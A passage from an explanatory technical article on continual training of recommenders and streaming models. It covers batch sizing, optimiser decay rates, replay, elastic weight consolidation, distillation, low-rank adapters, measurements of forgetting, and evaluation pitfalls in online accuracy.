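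For most recommenders, a second of extra delay makes no practical difference, because waiting for labels and publishing weights already take many minutes. An operator can therefore use batches well above the minimum size, which leaves the device some spare time. Pinterest's advertising model trains on each day's new data in batches of 2,000, according to *The Evolution of Embedding Table Optimization and Multi-Epoch Training* (2025).

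Tests on stored data can point to the wrong batch size for a live system. In *Stochastic Communication Avoidance for Recommendation Systems*, click predictors trained for one hour reached 80.51% accuracy with batches of 2,048, 80.72% with 8,192 and 79.59% with 65,536. After ten hours, the accuracies for batch sizes up to 8,192 were within 0.01 points of each other. Larger batches processed more stored data in the hour, which helped the middle sizes. In a live system, every batch size that keeps up with incoming data trains on the same examples, so a larger batch loses this advantage and still takes fewer steps.

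Switching from stored to live data also changes the number of machines used. Kurian and colleagues describe how Google trains its advertising models on months of stored data with 64 to 256 chips, then trains on the live stream with one to four. An engineer who reduces the batch size at that point also has to reduce the learning rate.

### Optimisers with a memory

The one-weight model uses plain gradient descent, but many trainers use Adam. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade from these averages.

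The optimizer's running averages decay once per step, so changing B changes how many examples they cover. With β₂ = 0.999, an old gradient's contribution halves after about 693 steps, which is 1.4 million examples in Pinterest's model, which uses this value. With B = 1, it would halve after only 693 examples, and the average of squared gradients would swing with every burst of unusual traffic. Keeping the half-life at 1.4 million examples would then require β₂ = 0.9999995.

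Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) tested this correction in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*. They trained language models with batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences, adjusting β₂ so that the averages always covered the same amount of text. Training was then stable even at B = 1, where earlier work had reported failures. In a wide search on a model with 30 million weights, all four optimisers they tried did best at the smallest batch size, and plain gradient descent was competitive with the others.

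This experiment is limited as evidence about live systems. Each sequence gave the model 512 tokens to predict, whereas an example for a click predictor has a single label. The models also trained on a fixed collection of web text, so there was no drift to follow. Still, Marek and colleagues' advice to use the smallest batch that reaches the hardware's full speed fits a live system well. They also advise against gradient accumulation on a single device, which adds up the gradients of several small batches before taking one step, because taking a step after each small batch would require nearly the same computation.

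Large batches cause a similar problem for momentum, the running average of gradients that β₁ controls. With β₁ = 0.9, a gradient's influence halves in about 6.6 steps. At 1,000 examples a second, that takes 0.8 seconds with batches of 128 and 6.7 seconds with batches of 1,024. If the right answer suddenly reverses, momentum keeps pushing the weights in the old direction for longer with the larger batches.

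### Where small batches fail

Examples in the one-weight model are independent, but in a live stream one person scrolling quickly can fill much of a small batch. Suppose a batch of 128 contains 16 examples from each of eight people, and the errors of any two examples from the same person have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the batch's average is then 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5 times what it would be for 128 independent examples, so the batch is as noisy as one of about 15 independent examples. Capping the number of examples per person reduces the problem, as does a larger batch if it brings in more people rather than more examples from the same ones.

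A single extreme example can also do harm in a small batch, because there are few other examples to average it with. A simple defence is to take smaller steps when the loss is high. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on the damage one step can do to a model's older abilities. For small steps, this bound grows with the learning rate times the square root of the batch's loss, so the method divides the learning rate by the square root of the recent average loss. In one test, a language model with four billion weights learned facts about invented authors. With this method it answered 83.3% of questions correctly, against 83.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. Its average score on four general benchmarks rose by 0.1 points, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by 9.6.

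This rule would be dangerous if an operator applied it to one example at a time. At a predicted probability of 10%, the loss is about 22 times higher after a tap than after no tap, so a tap would get about a fifth of the learning rate of an example without one. If 10% of people tapped, a model that predicted the same probability for everyone, with no upper limit on the learning rate, would settle near 0.2% because the rule would discount most of the evidence from taps. Averaging the loss over many recent examples, as Prashant and colleagues do over recent batches, reduces this bias.

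Some networks cannot train on single examples without a change to their design. Batch normalisation, a common layer in image classifiers, rescales each internal value by subtracting its average over the batch and dividing by its spread. In a fully connected layer with a batch of one, the average is the value itself, so the result is always zero and the information is lost. In small batches from a stream, the average also depends on which users are online. Layer normalisation avoids both problems by computing the average and spread over the values within one example.

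Large batches are better when feedback is noisy. In reinforcement learning, a network learns from a reward, which scores what it did, instead of from a correct answer, and the same action can earn very different rewards on different occasions. In the one-weight model, multiplying the noise variance by 100 reduces the best learning rate per example by a factor of about 4.6. The batch size at which h reaches 1 then rises from about 1,350 to about 6,300, so batches can be larger without adding lag or noise. The model understates the benefit of large batches, because in a real network many small random steps may not cancel out. Cursor, which trains a language model on its users' reactions, needs large batches for this reason.

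### Learning from one example at a time

Some researchers have successfully updated networks on single examples, which is easiest when very little of the network changes. In *Online Continual Learning for Embedded Devices*, Hayes and Kanan (2022) trained image classifiers for phones and headsets on one image at a time. They froze most of the network and trained only the final layer, using seven methods. They cite earlier work in which such a method finished in 30 minutes, while batch methods needed more than 60 hours. Much of that time saving probably comes from leaving most of the weights unchanged rather than from the batch size.

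One method keeps an average of the images in each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. After c images of a class, the next one moves the average a fraction h = 1/(c + 1) of the way toward it, so h shrinks as data accumulates. This works well when classes are stable, but if a class's true average moves steadily, the average of all its images since the start lags behind by half the elapsed time.

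Training a whole network one example at a time is harder, and the best evidence that it can work comes from reinforcement learning. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tested three standard methods, DQN, SAC and PPO, which normally store between about 2,000 and a million past interactions and train on batches of them. When the store was cut to one interaction, typical performance across 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks fell close to that of random play, even with the best of 30 settings chosen for each task.

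They then built a set of methods, Stream-X, that replace the missing averages in other ways. Running estimates of the mean and spread put inputs and rewards on a common scale, and layer normalisation does the same inside the network. A decaying sum of recent gradients, called an eligibility trace, allows a reward to adjust predictions from several steps earlier. Stream-X also limits how far one example can move any weight. For each weight, the trainer keeps a fading record, m, of the largest change that recent examples have called for. With every new example, m first shrinks to a fraction β of its old value. If the new example calls for a change u that is larger in size than m, then m rises to the size of u. The weight moves by

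$$\Delta w = \frac{\alpha\,u}{m + \varepsilon}$$

Here α is the step size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Because m is never smaller than the size of u, no weight moves by more than α in one step. This limits the damage from an extreme example, but such an example slows learning for a while afterwards. Suppose that the changes are usually around 0.1 and one of 10 arrives. The weight moves by α, but m is now 10, so the next ordinary change moves it by only 0.01α. With β = 0.99, m takes about 460 steps to return to 0.1.

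Stream-X often matched the batch methods when each method used one group of settings for all tasks. It also coped better with sudden change. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a floor that switched between high and low friction every two million steps. The Stream-X version recovered after every switch and improved on later visits to each floor. SAC collapsed after the first switch and never recovered. Its store of a million past interactions can explain only the early part of that failure, because new interactions soon replaced the old ones. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell how much of the advantage came from working without stored data and how much from the other changes. They also ran the method on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory, where it learned the video game Pong from pixels and went from winning 45% of its games to 97%.

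In the latest version of the idea, *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026), the trainer chooses how much the network's output should change, for example enough to close 5% of the current error, and then solves for the step size that would produce that change. For a prediction V, the step size is the chosen fraction divided by the squared length of V's gradient. The fraction corresponds to h in the one-weight model, so one setting can work across networks whose gradients differ greatly in size. In tests on simulated robots, the output changed by close to the intended amount.

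The method also depends less on the other Stream-X safeguards. On a walking task, removing the reward scaling cut the earlier method's score from 4,898 to 558, while the new method's score only fell from 5,513 to 5,423. Each of the new method's updates needs less than a hundredth of the arithmetic of a SAC update. Sharifnassab and colleagues warn that a step size that depends on the current example can change the average direction of learning, the same problem as in the click example, though they saw no harm from this in their experiments. A step that suits one situation can also cause large unintended changes in others, because all situations share the same weights.

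Learning from each example once and then discarding it also wastes data. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) extracts more from each interaction by training the network to predict its own later internal representations. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) notes that tasks such as walking on four legs or handling objects are inefficient to learn from scratch this way. It instead uses single-example updates to adapt a robot that has already trained in batches, which is closer to the situation of a deployed recommender.

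The Stream-X experiments used small networks, so they don't show whether the method works on a click predictor with billions of embedding values. A game-playing agent produces one interaction at a time and can wait for each update, while a busy feed produces thousands of examples a second. With B = 1, the step-time inequality requires r to be at most 1/(a + c), or about 25 examples a second with the invented costs. The small shop from the earlier example gets one labelled example every two seconds, so it could train on each one as it arrives and keep its device busy only 2% of the time. It would still need bounded steps and layers that work on single examples, because a batch of one can't average out a bad example.

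## Limiting catastrophic forgetting

A training step can worsen answers unrelated to the new data because every request uses the same weights. Operators limit this forgetting by mixing in old examples, penalising changes to important weights, comparing the model with an earlier version of itself, or freezing most of the weights. A model with two weights is enough to show why forgetting happens, and why some of these methods can prevent it while others only replace one error with another.

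### Forgetting in a model with two weights

Suppose a click predictor computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is always 1, and x₂ is 1 for cooking fans and 0 for everyone else. Last month only cooking fans used the app, and they always tapped on a certain video, so the model should output 1 for the input (1, 1), which it does with weights (0.5, 0.5). This week only other people use the app, and they never tap on the video, so the model should output 0 for the input (1, 0), but it outputs 0.5.

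If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is the error times the input. For the new input, the gradient starts at 0.5 × (1, 0), so each step lowers w₁ and leaves w₂ unchanged until the weights reach (0, 0.5). The answer for the new input is then correct, but the answer for cooking fans has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

The prediction for cooking fans went wrong because it depends on the shared weight w₁ as well as their own weight, which never changed. In a real recommender, all users share the dense weights in the same way, so updating them can make predictions wrong even for a user who is inactive.

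Replay fixes this by putting the old example back into the mini-batch. At first the old example contributes no gradient, because the model still answers it correctly. Once w₁ has fallen a little, the model's output for the old example is too low, and that example's gradient pushes both weights up. The new example keeps pulling w₁ down, so only w₂ ends up higher. Training stops at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, where the model outputs 1 for the old input and 0 for the new one.

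Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a protection that needs no old examples, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

$$L(w) = L_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

$w_i^*$ is the value of weight i after the old training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance $F_i$ measures how sharply the old loss rises when weight i alone moves. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

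In the example, both weights have importance 1 because changing either one by the same amount has the same effect on the old answer. With λ = 1, the new data pull w₁ towards 0 and the penalty pulls it towards 0.5, so it settles halfway, at 0.25, while w₂ does not change.

| Training | Final weights | Answer for (1, 1), should be 1 | Answer for (1, 0), should be 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
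| New data alone | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| New data with replay | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| New data with EWC, λ = 1 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Changing the penalty strength λ doesn't help, because the errors on the old and new answers always add up to 0.5. A stronger penalty only moves error from the old answer to the new one.

The fault lies in how EWC measures importance. The old answer depends on the sum of the weights, so lowering w₁ does no harm if w₂ rises by the same amount. If the weights change by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the old loss rises by

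$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2 + 2\Delta_1\Delta_2\right)$$

EWC keeps the two squared terms and drops the last term, which accounts for how a change in one weight can offset a change in the other. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) does not change the old answer, yet EWC gives the move a penalty of 0.25. With the last term included, the penalty at (0, 1) would be zero, and training would end there for any positive λ.

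The Fisher information matrix is the complete table of importances, with one entry for every pair of weights. EWC uses only its diagonal, the entries that pair each weight with itself. *SLE-FNO* (2026) notes that the full matrix is too large to store. For a network with half a billion weights, it would have 250 quadrillion entries. Smaller approximations can recover part of what the diagonal leaves out. In the example, the matrix is a single vector multiplied by itself, a form that *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) uses for image generators.

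### Replay in practice

A trainer with replay keeps a buffer of M stored examples and works in a loop:

1. Draw k examples at random from the buffer.
2. Add them to the B examples that have just arrived, and take one step on all B + k.
3. Offer each new example to the buffer. If the buffer has room, store the example.
4. If the buffer is full and this is the n-th example since the start, pick a random whole number from 1 to n. If the number is M or less, overwrite that slot. Otherwise discard the example.

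Drawing before storing ensures that no example enters the same mini-batch twice. The rule in steps 3 and 4 is reservoir sampling, which *Beyond Class Marginals* (2026) calls standard in this field. It suits a stream because the operator doesn't need to know how long the stream will be. After n examples, each has the same chance, M/n, of being in the buffer. To see why, suppose this holds after n examples. The next one enters with probability M/(n + 1) and overwrites any particular slot with probability 1/(n + 1). A stored example therefore survives with probability n/(n + 1), so each earlier example is now in the buffer with probability M/n × n/(n + 1) = M/(n + 1).

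This fairness is a problem for a feed. At 2,000 examples a second, about 173 million arrive each day. After 30 days, a buffer of a million holds about 33,000 from each day, so more than three quarters of it is over a week old. If the feed only shows videos from the past week, most of the buffer's examples are about videos it no longer shows.

An operator can favour recent data in the buffer by admitting each new example with the same small probability q and overwriting a random slot. If the buffer has M slots and r new examples arrive per second, a stored example lasts M/(qr) seconds on average. Keeping examples for three days on average means admitting about one in 520, and only a tenth of the buffer will then be more than a week old. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* uses a different method.

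In a 2026 paper, the trainer keeps one store for the latest text and a separate long-term reservoir, and draws a fixed share of every replay batch from each.

Random choice can also throw away useful examples. *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (2026) reports that keeping a fixed number of well-chosen examples per class, usually up to 100, generally works much better than reservoir sampling. *CARES* (2026) collects new examples in a temporary pool by reservoir sampling, then fills the buffer with the old and new candidates that best cover the variety within each class. *Beyond Class Marginals* describes MIR, a method that chooses examples at the moment of replay. It tries out the next update and replays the stored examples whose loss that update would increase. In the two-weight model, MIR would pick out the cooking fans at once, but it needs extra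 computation at every step.

Recommenders have no small set of classes to balance. *Continual Recommender Systems* (Yoo, Kang and Tong, 2025) describes some methods that select past interactions by how often they occur and others that keep the ones the model got wrong.

The operator also has to choose replay's share of each batch, k/(B + k). In the two-weight model the share affects only the speed of training, because one set of weights fits both examples. When old and new labels contradict each other, the share also affects what the model learns. Suppose people used to tap on a video and have stopped. If a fifth of the examples for that request are replayed taps and the rest are new non-taps, the model learns to predict a 20% chance of a tap, when the right answer is zero.

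Computation usually limits replay more than storage does. A million stored examples at two kilobytes each take up only two gigabytes. But replaying one old example for each new one doubles the part of each update's computation that grows with batch size, so on a fast stream the trainer may have to skip new data.

### Elastic weight consolidation in practice

To use elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the operator picks a checkpoint to protect and runs a sample of the data it handles well through the network. For each example, the trainer squares each weight's gradient of the log-likelihood. It averages the squares over the sample and saves the result as $F_i$, along with a copy of the weights, $w_i^*$. From then on, it adds $\lambda F_i (w_i - w_i^*)$ to each weight's loss gradient. This requires storing two extra numbers per weight and doing very little extra arithmetic.

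Estimating the importances also takes little computation. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 images were enough to estimate them for a classifier of small photographs. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaces the usual calculation with the average of squared gradients that Adam already keeps. This worked slightly better than the usual calculation in all three of the paper's continual-learning tests.

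Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, then on a series of versions of the same digits, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. With plain gradient descent, the network forgot the earlier versions. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved the first version but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), it learned each new version and retained the old ones with only a modest rise in errors. They also trained one agent on ten Atari games in turn. Without EWC it never learned to play more than one, and with EWC it learned several.

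These experiments had separate tasks, and in the Atari test a program worked out which game the agent was playing. A live stream has no such boundaries, so the operator must decide when to move the anchor $w^*$. If the anchor stays at last spring's weights, it ties the model to the preferences users had then. If it moves with every release, it only slows forgetting between releases, and the forgetting can still add up.

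EWC also performs poorly when the model isn't told which task each example belongs to, as earlier work found, so *Fishers for Free?* tests it only where the model is told. De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, explain why this happens in classifiers that acquire new classes. Training on an example of a new class raises that class's score and lowers the others, including those of classes the model learned earlier. This unwanted push differs from example to example, but at any given weights EWC's penalty applies the same correction to all of them, so it can't cancel the push, even with the full Fisher matrix. A recommender that chooses the next video from a whole catalogue has the same problem whenever new videos arrive.

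De Haan and colleagues build a penalty on forgetting into the network's internal activity. For each example, the activity settles into a state that balances the new answer against the old knowledge before the weights change. Without replay, the method beat earlier penalties on standard benchmarks, but a live system would have to wait for the activity to settle before each update.

### Distillation from an earlier checkpoint

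Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. To limit forgetting, the trainer freezes an earlier checkpoint and penalises the current model when its outputs differ from the checkpoint's. The weights can change freely as long as the outputs stay the same, which avoids EWC's error in the two-weight model.

Fan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Light distillation for Incremental Graph Convolution Collaborative Filtering*, apply this to a recommender that learns from the network of links between users and items. They split the data into successive periods. For each user u and item i that interacted in period t − 1, they compare the old model's preference score with the current one:

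$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{|S_{t-1}|}\sum_{(u,i)\in S_{t-1}} \left(s^{t-1}_{u,i} - s^{t}_{u,i}\right)^2$$

$S_{t-1}$ is the set of those interactions. The method also adds a small penalty on large weights. On two public datasets of visits and reviews, it improved recall, the share of relevant items found in the top 20 suggestions, by 5.4% and 10.6% over plain fine-tuning. Training was 1.5 to 9.5 times faster than with existing methods, several of which also compare the models' internal representations. The test data came from the period after training, so the gain reflects old knowledge that was still useful.

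How well distillation protects old answers depends on the inputs used to compare the old and new models. In the two-weight model, comparing answers on the old input (1, 1) works exactly like replay and leads to (0, 1). On the new input (1, 0), the old model's answer is 0.5 and the label is 0. If the trainer has only this input and counts both targets equally, training stops at (0.25, 0.5), the same place as EWC. Without old inputs, distillation protects old answers only as far as the new inputs resemble the old ones, which is why Fan and colleagues still need the previous period's interactions.

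Keeping the old checkpoint in memory and running it for every comparison adds a forward pass, which is roughly a third of the work of a training step. DER needs less computation because it stores the old model's outputs with each example in the replay buffer. DER++ also trains on the true labels, which helps when the old model was wrong, since distillation also preserves the old model's mistakes.

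### Frozen layers and low-rank adaptation

The crudest way to limit forgetting is to freeze some of the weights, so that training no longer changes them. This also takes the least computation, because the trainer can skip part of the gradient calculation. In the two-weight model, it fails whichever weight is frozen. Freezing w₁ keeps the old answer right but prevents the model from ever learning the new one, while freezing w₂ does not reduce forgetting at all. In a deep network, freezing the early layers works better if they compute general features that both old and new data need.

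Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights of a layer, W₀, and trains a small addition:

$$W = W_0 + UV$$

If W₀ is 1,000 by 1,000, U might be 1,000 by 8 and V 8 by 1,000, so the trainer changes 16,000 weights instead of a million. The operator can remove the added product UV at any time and get the original layer back exactly. But UV applies to every input, so the model can still forget while it is in place.

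Yoo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-based Generative Recommender Systems*, tested several ways of updating such an adapter. They adapted Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, to predict the next product an Amazon customer would review. They trained it on the earliest data, then on later blocks in time order. The simplest method kept training a single adapter. The cumulative method, common in image classification, froze each block's adapter and added a new one on top.

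On the musical instruments data, the original cumulative method scored 27% below the single adapter. Dividing the same data so that each block had different customers reduced the gap to 8%. Frozen adapters work best when each block is a separate task. When customers return, their preferences change, but a frozen adapter keeps contributing the old ones.

Yoo and colleagues therefore kept one adapter and added a penalty for moving away from its previous state, a method they call PESO. They compared it with a variant of the cumulative method that performed better than the original. The scores below are for the final block on musical instruments, and a higher score means the right product appeared nearer the top of the list.

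| Method | Customers returning after an absence | New customers |
|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 0.0154 | 0.0116 |
| Cumulative adapters | 0.0164 | 0.0101 |
| PESO | 0.0170 | 0.0122 |

The single adapter forgot returning customers, the cumulative one adapted poorly to new ones, and PESO did best on both. Averaged over three product categories, PESO beat the single adapter by about 4%. The best results came from a learning rate between a twentieth and a tenth of the one used for the initial training.

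Their analysis shows that, with the simplest form of the penalty, the adapter moves towards the new data in directions where those data give strong evidence and stays put where they give none. They see this as a way to preserve a lasting interest that a customer happened not to show this week. In the two-weight model, however, w₂ stays put for this reason and the old answer still goes wrong. Keeping one weight fixed preserves an answer only if the other weights that produce it also stay fixed.

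### Seven days of forgetting at Kuaishou

*KuaiRecV2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest published measurements of forgetting in a recommender that trains every day. Its dataset covers 30 days on Kuaishou, with 124,000 users, 24 million videos and 484 million interactions. It includes only users with at least 100 interactions in that period. Each day's candidate pool contains only videos uploaded within the past seven days.

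The model in the forgetting test, MiniOneRec, is a generative recommender. Each video has an eight-symbol code, and the model predicts the user's next click by generating that video's code one symbol at a time. It starts from a language model with half a billion weights. Each day, training continues from the previous day's weights and makes one pass through the new clicks. The team holds out each user's last interaction of the day for testing and measures the hit rate on the model's top 50 suggestions.

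To measure forgetting, the team scored each day's checkpoint on the Day 1 tests. They compared ordinary training with EWC applied to LoRA adapters and with a replay buffer holding 5% of earlier training examples. The table's second column, derived from the seven-day rule, shows how many of the seven upload days in Day 1's pool still had videos available.

| Model trained through | Upload days still in the pool | No protection | EWC on LoRA | 5% replay |
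|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 7 of 7 | 39.09 | 38.67 | 39.09 |
| Day 2 | 6 of 7 | 17.89 | 22.93 | 25.24 |
| Day 3 | 5 of 7 | 6.625 | 7.18 | 10.26 |
| Day 4 | 4 of 7 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 5.59 |
| Day 5 | 3 of 7 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 5.45 |
| Day 6 | 2 of 7 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 3.97 |
| Day 7 | 1 of 7 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 3.20 |

The table gives no unit, but the paper's other hit rates are per thousand, so 39.09 would be about 3.9% of tests. With at most one test per user, there are no more than 124,000 tests. On Day 7, the unprotected model would have at most about 24 hits and the EWC model about 25, so EWC made no measurable difference by the end of the week. Replay would have at most about 400 hits, down from about 4,800 on Day 1, which means it kept 8% of the original score, compared with 0.5% for the unprotected model.

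EWC raised the hit rate from 17.89 to 22.93 on Day 2. The benefit then faded, as one would expect if the penalty slows forgetting without stopping it. The comparison has no row for LoRA without EWC, so it doesn't separate their effects. The 5% replay figure is the share of past examples kept in the buffer, not the share of each batch. By Day 7, the buffer would hold about 30% of a day's worth of examples. If the trainer went through the buffer once, replay would make up roughly 23% of that day's training, and examples from Day 1 only about 4%.

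Much of this loss did not harm the service. By Day 7, the only correct answers from the Day 1 tests that Kuaishou could still show were videos uploaded on Day 1 itself, and from Day 8 it could show none of them. Even a perfect recommender for Day 7 would fail most of the Day 1 tests, because it would suggest newer videos.

Meanwhile, the model's hit rate on each day's own tests rose from 30.92 per thousand on Day 1 to 47.60 on Day 21, and was 41.83 on Day 30. The Day 1 figure differs from the 39.09 in the forgetting test, although both seem to describe the same measurement, so small differences between runs are not very reliable. These scores somewhat overstate the model's performance, since it had already trained on the rest of that day's clicks. Still, they would be hard to explain if the model were losing most of what it needed.

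The pool doesn't explain the whole drop, because the hit rate had fallen by 97% after Day 4, when videos from four of the seven upload days were still available. Part of the drop may come from viewers moving on to newer videos, and part from the model losing information about its users' lasting tastes. The Day 1 test can't separate these causes because it counts only predictions of the exact video. It would be more informative to check whether the model still predicted the right first symbol of the video's code, which stands for a broad group of similar videos. Li and colleagues give the replay model's scores only for the Day 1 tests, so it is unclear whether replay made recommendations better or worse for the current day.

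### Telling harmful forgetting from useful forgetting

Forgetting is harmful if an older checkpoint performs better than the current model on some of today's requests. If the current model performs better on every kind of request that still arrives, its poor score on last month's data is no reason to change anything. In the two-weight model, the drop in the prediction for cooking fans from 1 to 0.5 is harmful if they still tap on the video. If they have stopped, the correct prediction is now 0, and forgetting has moved the model halfway there.

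An operator can apply this rule with ordinary logs:

1. Keep a checkpoint from a week or a month ago, and let it score current requests without showing its choices to anyone.
2. Sort the requests into groups that the recent stream may have neglected, such as users returning after an absence, rare topics and small languages.
3. Compare the two models in each group, counting only items that both have trained on.
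4. Where the old checkpoint wins by more than chance, add replay for that group and compare again.

The comparison favours the current model because users can tap only on videos it chose to show, so a narrow win for it is weak evidence that it is better. Testing on current requests also can't detect the loss of an out-of-season pattern. For holiday shopping, last December's logs are the best available test, even though some of the products are no longer sold.

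Yoo and colleagues' results for returning customers come close to this test, because the model has to predict what those customers want now. On that measure, PESO beat the unprotected adapter by about 10%, a much smaller difference than the near-total collapse on Kuaishou's Day 1 tests. The two results come from different models and markets, and products stay relevant longer than short videos, but they suggest how much a test on old answers can overstate the damage from forgetting.

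Another way to find out whether old data still help is to train one model on new data alone and another on the whole history, then score both on the next period. *SA-CAISR* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on four public datasets, using a sequence model that predicts each user's next item. The figures are percentage recall in the top 20. The replay method, ADER, stores selected past interactions.

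| Dataset | New data only | Whole history | Replay | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGINETICA, shopping, weekly updates | 39.4 | 44.8 | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| YOOCHOOSE, shopping, daily updates | 68.9 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 69.1 |
| Gowalla, visits to places | 61.8 | 72.1 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| Amazon Sports, product reviews | 21.9 | 20.2 | 21.8 | 20.8 |

Using the whole history improved results by ten points on Gowalla, where people keep returning to the same places. On Amazon Sports, whose records span more than 20 years, it made predictions worse, and replay brought no gain. An operator who found the same pattern in their own logs would have little reason to protect old knowledge. EWC did worse than no protection on two of the four datasets. Song and colleagues left out test items that had not appeared before, which probably makes old data look more useful than they would be in a feed full of new videos.

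### Protecting a model without storing user data

A replay buffer stores records of individual users' behavior. Song and colleagues object that keeping interaction logs, even a sample of them, raises privacy concerns and complicates compliance with data protection law. If a service promises to delete logs after 30 days, it must also delete them from the buffer, so it can't use a reservoir that keeps examples from the first day on. When a user requests deletion, the service must remove that user's data from the buffer too.

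SA-CAISR needs only the previous model and the new data. The trainer freezes a copy of the previous model and runs each new batch through it. It treats weights with large squared gradients on the new data as out of date and switches each of them off at random, with a probability that grows with the size of the gradient. The updated model then uses this filtered copy as a teacher, learning to give each user's history a representation close to the teacher's and distinct from those of other users in the batch. EWC protects weights with large squared gradients because it computes the gradients on old data. SA-CAISR computes them on new data, so it treats large values as a reason to discard the old weights.

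The method Song and colleagues tested had higher recall than replay on all four datasets, by 2% on average, and took 47% less time to train. They also report that it used 97.5% less memory, but this is weak evidence about how much memory replay needs in general. Their replay program used between 53 and 92 gigabytes, while retraining on the whole history needed only about two. The stored interactions must therefore be small, and the excess must come from how that program works.

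Other methods replace real records with less personal data. *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* condenses each class into a few prototypes. Generative replay, which *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) lists among the alternatives to stored data, uses an auxiliary model to produce artificial versions of old examples. That model also learns from the stream, so it needs protection from forgetting too.

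Deleting the buffer still leaves traces of people's data in the weights, and removing one person's influence from a network is much harder than deleting their rows from a table. Many recommenders already store users' histories because the model needs them as inputs. For such a service, a short-lived buffer that follows the same deletion rules adds little new privacy risk, and replay protected old knowledge better than EWC did in most of these experiments. Methods without a buffer make more sense where the law or a promise to users rules out keeping the records, as with medical data or private messages.

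## Detecting overfitting to the latest data and loss of the ability to learn

A live model can keep its old knowledge and still learn badly from new data. It may memorise the latest labels instead of learning lasting patterns, or it may slowly lose its ability to learn. Online accuracy often doesn't reveal either problem, because a model can score well on the next few examples by repeating the last few labels.

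### Why the last label predicts the next one

Examples that arrive together often come from the same person or event. For example, a tourist uploads thirty photos of the Eiffel Tower in a row, or a bored user of the video feed skips ten clips in succession. A model that has just trained on the first few photos can label the rest correctly by favouring "Eiffel Tower" regardless of what the picture shows.

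Drift produces the same resemblance. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) proves that any stream with drift has dependence between examples over time. Suppose people tapped on dance clips until March and then stopped. The labels of the last few dance clips show whether the change has happened, so they help to predict the next label, whereas the tourist's photos don't help to predict what the next visitor will upload.

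Researchers met the problem long before deep networks trained on streams. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) compared a standard classifier, equipped with a drift detector, with a rule that always predicts the previous label. On Electricity, a common test stream, the classifier reached 81.23% and the rule 85.33%. A measure called Kappa-Temporal corrects for this by dividing the model's lead over the rule by the largest lead possible:

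$$\kappa = \frac{p - p_{\text{last}}}{1 - p_{\text{last}}}$$

Here p is the model's accuracy and $p_{\text{last}}$ is the rule's. The classifier's score on Electricity is −0.28, so although its accuracy looked respectable, it was less accurate than the rule, which uses no model.

### The blind classifier and OverAdapt

The 2023 study *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* showed that the same flaw affected the main tests for deep networks. It used two streams of photographs in their original order. CGLM contains landmark pictures uploaded to Wikimedia Commons, and the model must name each landmark from 10,788 possibilities. CLOC contains 39 million Flickr photos, and the model must place each one in one of about 700 regions.

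The team's blind classifier predicts the most common label among the last K examples, without using the image. On the landmark stream it did best with K = 1, which repeats the last label, and was right 50% of the time, against 0.01% for random guessing. On CLOC it reached 17% with K = 10, against 2% for the random baseline.

The team built a network called OverAdapt to test whether a real network could exploit the same pattern. It starts with a network that has already learned general visual features, freezes every layer except the last, and trains that layer only on the newest examples. On the landmark stream, it beat the best existing method by more than 30 points. The table compares it with two variants on online accuracy and retention, both in percent.

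| Training examples | Weights trained | Landmarks, online | Landmarks, retention | CLOC, online | CLOC, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only (OverAdapt) | Last layer | 82 | 5 | 27 | 1 |
| Newest only | All | 78 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Random from everything stored | All | 34 | 42 | 14 | 18 |

The choice of training examples explains most of the difference. Training on the newest examples more than doubled online accuracy on the landmark stream but cut retention to a sixth. The small gap between the first two rows is harder to interpret because OverAdapt started from a different pretrained network than the other two.

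### Near-future accuracy

The team's remedy is to test the model a little further ahead. Near-future accuracy scores the model $f_t$, which has trained on the stream up to example t, on an example that arrives S places after the next one:

$$a_t = \mathbb{1}\{f_t(x_{t+1+S}) = y_{t+1+S}\}$$

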